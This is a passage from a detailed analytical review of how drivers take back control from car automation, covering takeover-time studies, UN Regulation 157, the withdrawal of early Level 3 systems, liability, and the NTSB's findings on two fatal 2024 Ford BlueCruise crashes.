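Two drivers on the bend ended up in the neighbouring lane because they took over too late. Overall, though, the differences in reaction time and lane keeping between the three places were not statistically significant. With 16 drivers, this is weak evidence that the road made no difference. Drivers without a warning tone wandered further from the centre of the lane on the bend, but the type of warning made no significant difference on the straight, so a poor warning seems to have mattered less on an easy road.

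Geometry suggests why. A car about 1.8 metres wide in the middle of Naujoks's 3.75-metre lane has roughly one metre to spare on each side. If it stops steering on a straight, it stays in its lane for some time. If it goes straight on at speed *v* where the road bends with radius *R*, it drifts about (*vt*)²/2*R* from its line in *t* seconds. At 120 km/h on a bend with a radius of one kilometre, it drifts one metre in about 1.3 seconds, which is less than most takeover times. A Level 3 car should keep steering throughout the time budget, so this applies to a sudden failure, or to a Level 2 car that stops steering without warning.

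Schwarz's experiment included missing lane lines, a work zone and a sharp bend, but the published takeover times combine these with a slow vehicle ahead, so the situations can't be compared. Other simulator results on curves are mixed. Yun and Lee's *The Effects of Control Takeover Request Modality of Automated Vehicle* found takeovers considerably slower on curved roads than on straight ones. On a simulated Korean expressway, curvature did not change takeover time but did affect how long drivers took to settle. In another simulator comparison, drivers taking over at the start of a curved ramp performed worse and reported a higher workload than those at the start of a straight one. More notice reduced the problem.

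Dense traffic has a clearer effect on takeover time. In Zhang's review, other traffic added about half a second on average. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), summarised in the Delft review, younger drivers with no other task took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. More notice also helps where the road forces a manoeuvre. Damböck and colleagues (2012), as reported by Pampel and colleagues, found that drivers approaching a lane closure changed lanes in better time with eight seconds' notice than with four.

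These results make it likely that a hard location worsens driving after a takeover, but its effect on takeover time is uncertain. They do not show that a hard road worsens driving more after a takeover than it does when the driver has been in control all along. Testing that would require a group that drove the same bends and work zones by hand throughout, which neither Naujoks nor Schwarz had. Most drivers are familiar with bends and work zones. None of these experiments tested a layout that breaks drivers' expectations, such as a left exit, which is difficult in a different way.

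### Simulators against real cars

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, and only five of the 129 studies in Zhang's review used a real car. The simulator studies share the weaknesses of the 1990s Iowa experiments. The lack of danger may make drivers less inclined to hurry, but practice and expecting a request probably make them perform better than they would on the road. In Zhang's review, participants were about a second faster the second time they took over, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. The Delft drivers had used the automation for a minute at most before taking over, whereas the owner of a Level 3 car might go weeks without a takeover request and then get one after an hour of watching films.

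Simulator quality may matter less. Soares and colleagues found shorter takeover times and fewer crashes in simple experiments, which used basic simulators and gave drivers no other task. Zhang's team analysed more studies, controlled for several factors at once, and found no significant effect of simulator quality on takeover time. The lack of another task is therefore a more likely explanation for the shorter times.

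Results from real cars are broadly similar for attentive drivers. Schwarz and colleagues describe a test-track study for the US road safety agency in which drivers responded to an urgent request in 2.3 seconds without an external threat and 2.1 seconds with one. With a staged warning that included a countdown, they took 17 seconds. The Delft review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. Those were probably test drivers already watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a tablet would respond. *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology* (2021) describes on-road studies of takeover requests as very scarce.

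Researchers can get closer to ordinary Level 3 use by hiding a driver in the car. *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation* (Shi, 2024) reports two such studies. Participants were told that the car was driving itself, but a second person was driving it from the back. They took over sooner, and stayed further from a collision, when their previous activity made mental demands similar to those of driving. This supports the simulator findings about other tasks with evidence from a car in which a mistake could have real consequences.

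The largest set of real takeovers comes from Level 2 cars. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 of them from 364 drivers on ordinary roads, mostly in North America. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The takeovers did not necessarily cause the danger, since a car closing on another keeps getting closer until it brakes hard enough. But the pattern fits the simulator evidence that drivers take over before they have the situation under control.

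## UN Regulation 157 and the first Level 3 cars

Regulators have to decide how long a car on sale must wait for its driver to take over. UN Regulation 157 is the first international rule for cars whose drivers may look away from the road. It covers Level 3 systems that steer and control speed on motorways. It came into force in January 2021 with a limit of 60 km/h, and treaty records from the United Nations (2020) list 57 parties. An amended version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since January 2023 and sets out the handover in detail.

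### When the car must ask

A planned event is one the system can predict, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route. The system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds.

An unplanned event is one that the system can't foresee but that regulators consider very likely to happen at some point. The regulation's examples are road construction, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The car must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects such an event. Roadworks and missing markings are features of the road, while the other three can occur on any stretch. The list reflects what regulators expected, so it doesn't show how often each event causes a takeover.

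The car must also issue a takeover request if the driver may be unable to respond. It does so if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. Otherwise, the system must detect at least two signs of availability every 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and it issues a takeover request if the warning continues for 15 seconds. In the worst case, a driver who fell asleep at 130 km/h would travel for 45 seconds, or 1.6 kilometres, before the request began. These checks establish that the driver is awake and in position, but a driver absorbed in a film would pass them.

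### Ten seconds at 60 and 130 km/h

The takeover request begins with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on the car's own screen stops, but the driver's phone is unaffected. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and, if the car is moving, include a vibration. Requiring more than a visual signal fits the experiment by Naujoks and colleagues, in which the drivers who were slowest to respond had seen only a symbol.

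Meanwhile, the car keeps driving. It may slow down, but it is normally not allowed to stop unless something is in its way. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the takeover request before beginning this manoeuvre. Ten seconds is several times the average takeover time in experiments, though the slowest drivers have taken about twenty seconds.

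In ten seconds, a car covers 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. The stopping distances in the table assume braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre. The sensor ranges are the shortest the regulation permits for each top speed.

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered in ten seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
| Distance then needed to stop | 35 m | 163 m |
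| Least notice before a planned event | about 200 m | about 525 m |
| Minimum forward sensor range | 46 m | 150 m |
| Time to cover that range without slowing | 2.8 s | 4.2 s |

If a car travelling at 130 km/h gives the least notice of an exit that the regulation allows, and the driver takes over just before the ten seconds run out, she reaches the exit about four and a half seconds later at the same speed. Drivers in the experiments were still settling back into driving at that point. Most drivers would respond sooner, and the regulation also has a general requirement to allow enough time for a safe transition. But manufacturers could easily make the car ask a kilometre or two earlier, because the exit is on the map.

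An unplanned event may allow much less time. If the sensors have only the minimum range, a car that doesn't slow down will reach whatever they detect in three or four seconds. The car must wait ten seconds for the driver, but it will reach some hazards sooner than that and has to deal with those itself.

The driver can take over by steering firmly enough to override the system, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the car's sensors confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road or mirrors. However, a driver can look at the road without understanding the traffic on it. Calspan's check-out for the automated highway, which also had the driver act first, did test for some understanding.

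Once the system turns off, the car must not switch itself to Level 2 or any other mode that continuously steers or controls speed. It may only gradually reduce some corrective steering. This rule presumably helps stop drivers from thinking the car is still driving. But it also gives them almost the whole task at once, in the seconds when their steering was least steady in the experiments.

### Emergencies and failures

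A driver who is reading cannot respond to a car that suddenly cuts in, so the automation has to. If a collision is imminent, meaning that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not prevent it, the system must carry out an emergency manoeuvre by braking as hard as necessary or swerving. It may cross a lane line only if its sensors cover enough of the road around it. Afterwards it continues driving. If the driver tries to take over during the manoeuvre, the system may stay on until the danger has passed.

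The car must also be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which the system operates. So an approved Level 3 car in working order should stop by itself at the kind of blocked lane that drivers had to steer around at Delft and in many other takeover experiments. Those experiments therefore probably overstate the danger of an ordinary Level 3 takeover. They are a better guide to what happens when the automation fails to respond. The regulation also requires some of the automatic response that Bainbridge wanted for fast failures.

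Severe failures are an exception. If the car loses power, its brakes fail or a tyre bursts, it may begin stopping immediately. The regulation allows for the system being unable to meet its requirements in such cases, but the system should still aim for a safe handover. The driver could then have very little time to take over, when the automation is least able to help. Manufacturers try to make such cases rare by duplicating parts. Green Car Congress' *Mercedes-Benz begins sales of DRIVE PILOT Level 3 conditionally automated driving* (2022) describes backups for the system's brakes, steering, power supply and some of its sensors.

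During a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car heads for the safest stopping place it can reach. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, for example onto a hard shoulder. Slower systems may stop in their lane. Afterwards, the driver must restart the car before switching the automation back on.

### Only simple roads

Regulation 157 allows these systems only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The road's design must also prevent other vehicles from cutting across the car's path. In practice, this means motorways and similar roads.

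A driver who looks up from a screen is therefore unlikely to face a crossroads, a cyclist or a child on the kerb. Regulators may have chosen such roads because driving on them is easier to automate, but they are also easier for someone who has just stopped watching a film. The regulation keeps most handovers off difficult roads rather than improving those roads for drivers who take over.

A motorway with a left exit or a lane drop still qualifies under the regulation, and roadworks can complicate a simple stretch overnight. The system must slow down for tight bends and bad weather, and its takeover requests must not endanger anyone, but the regulation has no specific requirements for the layout of the road where the driver takes over. A system could request a takeover just before a confusing interchange and still meet the timing rules.

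### Drive Pilot, Personal Pilot and the systems that followed

In December 2021, Mercedes-Benz became the first manufacturer to meet the international requirements. German buyers could order its Drive Pilot system from May 2022. According to Green Car Congress, it cost €5,000 before tax on the S-Class saloon. The system worked only in heavy traffic on suitable motorway sections, at up to 60 km/h. If the driver ignored a takeover request for ten seconds, the car stopped.

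Mercedes brought the system to the United States in 2023. Jacobs writes in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* that American drivers could use it only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. The subscription cost $2,500 a year. In Germany, an update raised the limit to 95 km/h, but the system still needed good weather and a vehicle to follow, according to *Mercedes macht wohl Pause mit Fahrassistenz nach Level 3* (2026).

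BMW offered a similar system, Personal Pilot L3, in its 7 Series. The research company S&P Global says the early German systems worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved motorways. They cost €6,000 to €7,000 and switched off regularly.

Most of these conditions concern speed, light, weather or other traffic. When a jam cleared, rain began or the vehicle ahead turned off, the driver had to take over wherever the car was, probably often on a plain stretch of motorway. The handover depended on location only at the end of an approved section, such as an exit. The first Level 3 cars are therefore little evidence that automation usually reaches its limits where the road is unusual. Their narrow conditions kept each handover fairly easy but made handovers more frequent.

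Both companies have since withdrawn their systems. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class and EQS in 2026, and BMW is dropping Personal Pilot from the updated 7 Series. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its AutoDrive system in 2025 before it went on sale.

Mercedes is still working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 130 km/h, without a firm launch date, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. The company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that Drive Pilot had come too early, but in October he had spoken of a possible Level 3 launch in the next few years. Perez's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* reported in November 2026 that Mercedes planned to skip to Level 4, but Auto.cz gives a fuller account.

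Other manufacturers are only starting. Ford plans to offer a Level 3 system on affordable electric cars from 2028, according to a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE, and General Motors and Honda have also announced plans.

### Why the first systems were withdrawn

The reasons companies and analysts have given are commercial and technical. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that there was too little demand to make Level 3 profitable. S&P Global lists Stellantis's reasons as high cost, complicated validation and limited consumer interest. Mercedes had trouble with its supplier of lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, and ended the contract. auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr* adds that Drive Pilot's computers were not powerful enough for speeds above 95 km/h.

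Developing a Level 3 motorway system costs up to $1.5 billion, according to a McKinsey survey cited by TimesLIVE. That is roughly twice the cost of a Level 2 system that also works in cities. Mercedes now favours the Level 2 approach, and its newer system steers through junctions and responds to traffic lights.

None of these reasons is a crash or a failed handover. S&P Global judges that the early systems worked technically, but gives no crash or takeover figures. A product that few people bought, and could use only in slow traffic and good weather, would probably have had few serious crashes even if its handovers were poor. The withdrawal of these products after a short life is therefore not evidence that handovers are either dangerous or safe.

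Safety may still have contributed indirectly. Low speeds, daylight and a vehicle to follow make it easier for the automation to drive safely, and some also make a takeover easier. But limiting the system to these conditions left customers few chances to use it. A system that works at 130 km/h in varied weather would be far more useful, but its drivers would take over in conditions that the first Level 3 cars avoided.

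The cars themselves could provide better evidence, because Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs the time and cause of every takeover request. Causes include planned events, unplanned events and an unavailable driver. With enough of these logs, researchers could work out how often each cause occurs and how long drivers take to respond. But the required entries don't include the car's location, so without other data researchers could not tell whether takeovers cluster at unusual places on the road.

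### Permits and tests in China

While the German systems were disappearing, China approved its first Level 3 cars. On 15 December 2025, the industry ministry cleared two electric saloons for limited use on public roads, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*. The BAIC model may drive itself at up to 80 km/h on designated fast roads in Beijing, and the Changan model at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. Drivers may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long or leave the seat.

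Trials in Shanghai have similar restrictions. City News Service's *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats* says they are limited to speeds up to 80 km/h, clear days, and main roads without roadworks. Excluding roadworks removes one of the places where a system is most likely to need help and where the driver would have the most to work out after taking over.

More manufacturers joined the tests in late 2026. Volkswagen began testing on public roads in Hefei in October, and UA.News' *Volkswagen receives permit in China to test Level 3 system* reports that the company aims to deliver cars from the second half of 2027. On 3 December, TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported a permit for testing at a much higher speed than the first approvals allow. This permit does not allow customers to use the system at that speed.

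China has also published a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей*, it requires automation to be as safe as an attentive, skilled driver and includes rules on handing control back to the person.

### A broader UN rule

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved a broader regulation on automated driving systems. Countries have six months from a formal notice dated 30 July to object to the draft (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them do, it will come into force as Regulation 185 at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The forum also approved a parallel text for countries such as the United States and China to use as a template for their own laws.

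The new regulation covers Level 3 and above. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says manufacturers will have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* describes separate requirements for features that need a person to take over and features that do not. If a feature needs a person, the system must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and stop the car safely if nobody responds.

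GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal to exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if it already has approval under the new rule, so the older regulation would remain alongside the new one.

The new regulation could weaken the restriction to simple roads, because it applies to any system that does all the driving within its operational design domain, and a manufacturer might define a domain that includes city streets. Regulation 157 does not require proof that a driver can take over at a busy junction, because the system cannot operate there. A manufacturer that wanted such handovers under the new regulation would have to justify them, and the takeover experiments offer little evidence for doing so.

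### Who is liable during a handover

The driver remains responsible throughout at Level 2. According to German press accounts, responsibility passes to the manufacturer while a Level 3 system is driving. The law is less settled elsewhere, and a legal article cited by TimesLIVE called the division of responsibility between American drivers and carmakers murky.

City News Service reports that under a Chinese regulation from June 2025, the carmaker has the main responsibility while the system is active, and the driver is liable only after failing to respond to a takeover request. It is less clear who is liable if the driver responds but then drives badly.

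Suppose a car issues a takeover request, the driver takes control six seconds later, and she hits another vehicle three seconds after that. If liability follows control, she is liable for the crash, even though she may have had too little time to understand the traffic and the car may have detected the problem late. Drivers can still be settling into driving well after nine seconds, so a rule that transfers all liability when they touch the wheel would make them responsible for some of the consequences of a late request. But if carmakers remained liable for a minute after every takeover, they would pay for some ordinary bad driving.

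Responsibility is also hard to assign when a driver ignores a takeover request and the car crashes while stopping itself in a live lane. The automation chose where to stop, but the road may have offered nowhere better.

Regulation 157's recorder would help to settle such disputes. It logs the request, the driver's override and the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre. Its timestamps need only be accurate to within a second, which is coarse when many takeovers last two or three seconds. However, it must preserve the order of events that share a timestamp. The record would usually establish who had control, but not whether the driver had enough time or whether the system was working within its permitted conditions. Gong Min, an analyst at the bank UBS, expects disputes over those conditions to become heated.

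### Whether to skip Level 3

Supporters of Level 3 emphasise that it gives drivers time back. Britta Seeger, then Mercedes's head of marketing and sales, made this argument at the launch of Drive Pilot, and Doug Field of Ford makes it now. Even a very capable Level 2 system cannot do this, because its driver has to keep watching. Supporters can also argue that Level 3 divides responsibility more clearly. It seems fairer for the manufacturer to be responsible while the car is driving than for the driver to remain liable for a system that seldom needs help.

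John Krafcik, a former chief executive of the driverless-car company Waymo, told Reuters that companies and customers who had tried Level 3 were finding that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". The withdrawals support this for the first products. They are weaker evidence about a system that works at motorway speed, because a driver who can read for an hour on a long trip benefits much more than one who can read only in a traffic jam.

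Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, has a more technical objection. A Level 3 car must recognise that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving until the driver takes over, which Smith says takes six seconds or more. He thinks it makes more sense for regulators to allow Level 4 cars in a range of conditions wide enough to be useful.

Regulation 157 partly supports this objection. A car that can handle emergencies, drive for ten seconds after requesting a takeover and then stop unaided already does much of what Level 4 requires. The driver is still useful mainly for continuing the trip, avoiding a stop in a live lane and coping with severe failures. A manufacturer whose car could do the last two by itself would have little reason to rely on a human fallback for safety.

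But that remaining step may be large. Burzer does not expect Level 4 in Mercedes's production cars until after 2030. Until then, buyers who cannot get Level 3 will mostly get more capable Level 2 systems, whose drivers have to notice many of the automation's mistakes without a warning. Skipping Level 3 could leave more drivers doing this for years, even if Level 4 is the better goal.

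## The BlueCruise crashes: supervising a car that rarely needs help

A Level 2 driver has to catch the automation's mistakes without a takeover request. As the automation improves, its mistakes become rarer, so the driver has fewer reminders to keep watching. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two drivers who had stopped watching closely enough. Two Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph, eight days apart in early 2024. The crashes killed three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered to avoid them.

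BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph. They still have to watch the road, and a camera on the steering column tracks their eyes. If a driver looks away for five straight seconds, the car shows a warning, usually with a chime. If the driver keeps looking away, the warnings intensify, and eventually the car slows to 10 km/h or stops.

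### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, following directions on his car's central screen to a charging station. His Ford was in the middle of three lanes, travelling at 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. The NTSB could not establish why, but the Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit.

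The road was straight and lit, traffic was sparse, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Another driver, who was controlling her speed herself, had just come upon the Honda and changed to the right lane more quickly than usual, but without jerking the wheel. She saw the crash in her mirror 5 to 15 seconds later.

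The Ford had warned its driver to look at the road 29 seconds before the impact, and again 8 seconds before. At the second warning he was still about 270 metres from the Honda, which gave him far more time than most drivers needed in the takeover experiments. He evidently looked up, because the warnings did not escalate, but then he looked back at the screen. He spent four of the last five seconds looking at the screen and glanced at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all," and later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

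Police found no sign that he was intoxicated. He had bought the car new, driven it nearly 12,000 miles, and seemed to understand what BlueCruise could and couldn't do. The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to distraction and overreliance (trusting automation without monitoring it properly).

### Philadelphia

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, in a work zone on Interstate 95 where the speed limit had dropped from 55 to 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman in a Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out of it.

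The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre; Pennsylvania presumes impairment at 0.08. Her blood also contained THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but the amount could not show how recently she had used it. In March 2026 the Associated Press reported that she faced a charge of homicide while driving under the influence and that no trial date had been set.

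Twenty-six seconds before the impact, her car had warned her to look at the road. For the last five seconds, the monitoring system recorded her as looking through the windscreen and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a picture taken by the driver-facing camera two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

She also had less time to see the danger than the San Antonio driver. The road curved right over a slight crest, so she could see the Elantra from no more than 524 feet (160 metres) away. That gave her about five seconds at her speed, and would have given her nearly eight at the speed limit. A Hyundai Genesis just ahead of her may have hidden the Elantra until shortly before the crash. The Genesis swerved round the stopped cars, then lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road. Investigators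 could not establish when it changed lanes, because the Ford stored only two seconds of the relevant data.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver traveling at the speed limit would probably have had time to at least start avoiding the Elantra. This conclusion is less well supported than the similar one about San Antonio, because the Genesis driver did see the stopped cars and still crashed, although nobody knows how fast she was going before she swerved.

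### How both drivers passed as attentive

In San Antonio, the monitoring system failed because of its timer. Looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second countdown, so a driver could watch the screen for most of a journey without getting a warning by glancing up every few seconds. The system rated the driver attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash, although he spent four of them looking at the screen.

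In Philadelphia, the driver-monitoring system failed because of where its camera was. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. Investigators tested this in a parked Mach-E with a man of similar height to the driver. When he looked at a phone held on top of the wheel, upright or sideways, the system recorded him as looking through the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the dashboard, just below the windscreen, it usually detected that he was looking away. The system measured the direction of his gaze well enough, but couldn't determine from that what he was looking at.

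Stricter tests exist. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, requires better driver monitoring for its top ratings. The NTSB compares its rules with Ford's system:

| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's rules |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
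| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone in the hand | Not detected | Detected in certain positions |

These rules might not have prevented either crash. In San Antonio, a three-second limit would have brought the last warning forward by two to five seconds, but the driver already had enough time to respond after the warning he got. The ten-second total might have triggered another warning, but only if he hadn't looked at the road for two full seconds in between, which nobody knows. In Philadelphia, the driver seems to have held her phone near twelve o'clock on the wheel. Euro NCAP tests phone positions from nine to eleven and from one to three, so a car might pass and still miss a phone like hers.

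The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, has rated the safeguards in Level 2 cars since 2024. Some of its tests check whether the car detects a driver holding a phone-shaped object, and whether a weight hung on the steering wheel registers as a hand. Both the IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals, so the weaknesses in these two crashes are probably not unique to Ford.

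The law also differs between countries. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. It requires the car to check that the driver is engaged and to give escalating warnings if the driver is not. The European Union has required a distraction warning in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations and has no performance standard of its own for driver monitoring.

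### Why the car did not brake

The car's adaptive cruise control, collision warning and automatic emergency braking were all working normally, but none responded to the stationary car in its lane, each for its own reason. A driver might reasonably expect a car with these systems to respond.

According to the NTSB, Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Automotive Dive gives the threshold as 62 mph. In San Antonio, the cruise control therefore would not have slowed down for the Honda even at the legal 70 mph. Ford set this limit because radar can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and it was worried about cars braking hard on a motorway for no reason. The owner's manual did not mention the limit, although the driver was supposed to make up for the system's limitations.

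Emergency braking has a similar problem with false alarms, so it engages only when the combined radar and camera data indicate a hazard with very high confidence. In Philadelphia, the car first identified the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence level of zero, and the brakes would not engage below level five. The collision warning has a lower threshold, but the car requested it only in the last fifth of a second. There is less data from San Antonio because the module that should have recorded it saved nothing. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to react to a stationary car at night and at such speeds.

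When Ford built these cars, the US government's rating programme tested automatic braking for a stopped car only up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP only up to about 50 mph. From September 2029, a new US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped car at speeds up to 62 mph, and at least to brake for one at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped car at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. This would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

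Speed mattered most in Philadelphia. At 45 mph, the temporary limit, the cruise control's restriction on stationary vehicles would not have applied, and emergency braking would have operated in conditions much closer to those in which it had done well in tests. BlueCruise can follow speed limits through an option called Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, but drivers can leave it off or set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The NTSB inferred that it was off, since even the highest setting would have held the car to 65 mph. That inference assumes the camera had read the temporary signs, because the car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, which would have allowed 75.

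Bainbridge wanted an automatic response to fast failures. In these cars, that response was unreliable in exactly the conditions where a driver would have had the least time to react, and its backup was the driver supervising the car.

### Whether people can do this job

Both drivers misused BlueCruise, and one of them was drunk. Their misuse is one defence of the system, but research on Level 2 driving suggests that the San Antonio driver's behaviour, at least, was fairly ordinary.

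In a field trial that the NTSB cites, Reagan and colleagues (2025) found that drivers multitasked considerably more with a newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an older one from the same manufacturer. Mueller and colleagues (2025) studied a system that requires hands on the wheel and found that drivers got a first warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy said that drivers in this research had learned the warning sequences and used the gaps between them to do something else. If so, monitoring may partly train drivers to respond to the warnings rather than to watch the road.

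Rare hazards are also easy to miss. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people very short clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, viewers missed it 57% of the time, even though the hazards were sudden and obvious. Watching clips is different from driving, but the San Antonio driver also saw the road briefly, in glimpses of under half a second, and he had no reason to expect a stopped car on a quiet road.

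The evidence on crash rates is less alarming than the evidence on attention. A 2024 IIHS study compared Nissans and BMWs that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often, but the study did not find that they crashed more often either. Its cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise existed. Homendy and the IIHS conclude that Level 2 systems are conveniences, not safety features. By contrast, Homendy cites an IIHS finding that collision warning and automatic braking together halve rear-end crashes.

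Ford says in The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* that the technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and that customers have safely travelled more than half a billion miles with it. But whether drivers do pay attention is in dispute. The mileage means little without a crash rate for ordinary drivers on the same roads, and Ford's count of crashes is probably incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the Level 2 crashes reported to the US government, probably more because its cars usually report crashes to the company automatically than because they are less safe.

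In an early trial using General Motors' rival system, 80% of participants missed important cues when the automation switched off, according to Jacobs in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. This gave Ford some warning of trouble, and it redesigned its displays and messages before the launch. Clearer displays help drivers who are confused, but the San Antonio driver does not seem to have been confused about his role.

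### The recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. It issued six new recommendations:

- The Department of Transportation should publish guidelines for Level 2 systems, covering driver engagement, maximum speeds and which safety features must be on.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, should require three things in new Level 2 cars: automatic crash reports to the manufacturer, recording of what the automation was doing, and monitoring that counts repeated glances and isn't fooled by a phone.
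- Ford should improve its driver monitoring in the same way. It should also keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit.

In letters dated 14 April, the NTSB (2026) asked for responses within 90 days. Ford had already told the press that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and promised the recommendations "serious consideration" (quoted in Skores, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). In a longer version of the statement, in CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, Ford called alcohol a key factor in both incidents. That is misleading about San Antonio, where the driver who was drunk was the one in the stationary Honda.

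The remark about defects is fair in that nothing on either Ford had broken, but a system can work as designed and still be dangerous at its limits. NHTSA, which upgraded its own investigation of BlueCruise in January 2025, had identified 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving these and similar Fords. According to Automotive Dive, the agency wrote that the system's trouble detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night appeared to be a factor in the collisions.

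### What the roads contributed

None of the six recommendations concerns the road. The NTSB ruled out highway factors in both crashes, and its evidence that the layouts weren't confusing is convincing. The San Antonio site was straight and lit, with full-width lanes and wide shoulders. The Philadelphia work zone had narrower lanes and a tighter curve than usual, but the markings were clear, all the lanes were open, and speed limit signs stood at four points before the crash site. Neither driver misread the road, though the left exit in the 2018 Tesla crash at Mountain View was much harder to read than either site.

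Attentive people usually handle a stationary car on a clear, straight motorway well, but these cars handled it badly, so a human fallback should have helped a great deal. In San Antonio, the driver ahead avoided the stationary car by changing lanes. The fallback failed because the man using BlueCruise wasn't watching. A simpler road layout would not have made him watch, and might even have made looking away feel safer. Rumble strips at the edge of the road, which alert drivers who drift, would not have helped either, because BlueCruise kept both cars in their lanes.

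The road may have mattered more in Philadelphia, through a lack of space rather than by confusing anyone. The work zone had no right shoulder, and its left shoulder was 4.5 feet (1.4 metres) wide, too narrow for a Prius. The NTSB did not investigate why the two cars had stopped in a live lane, but they had no room beside them to pull completely off the road. A refuge area within reach might have removed the hazard. More space might also have helped the Genesis driver, who noticed the danger in time to avoid it but then lost control with barriers close on both sides.

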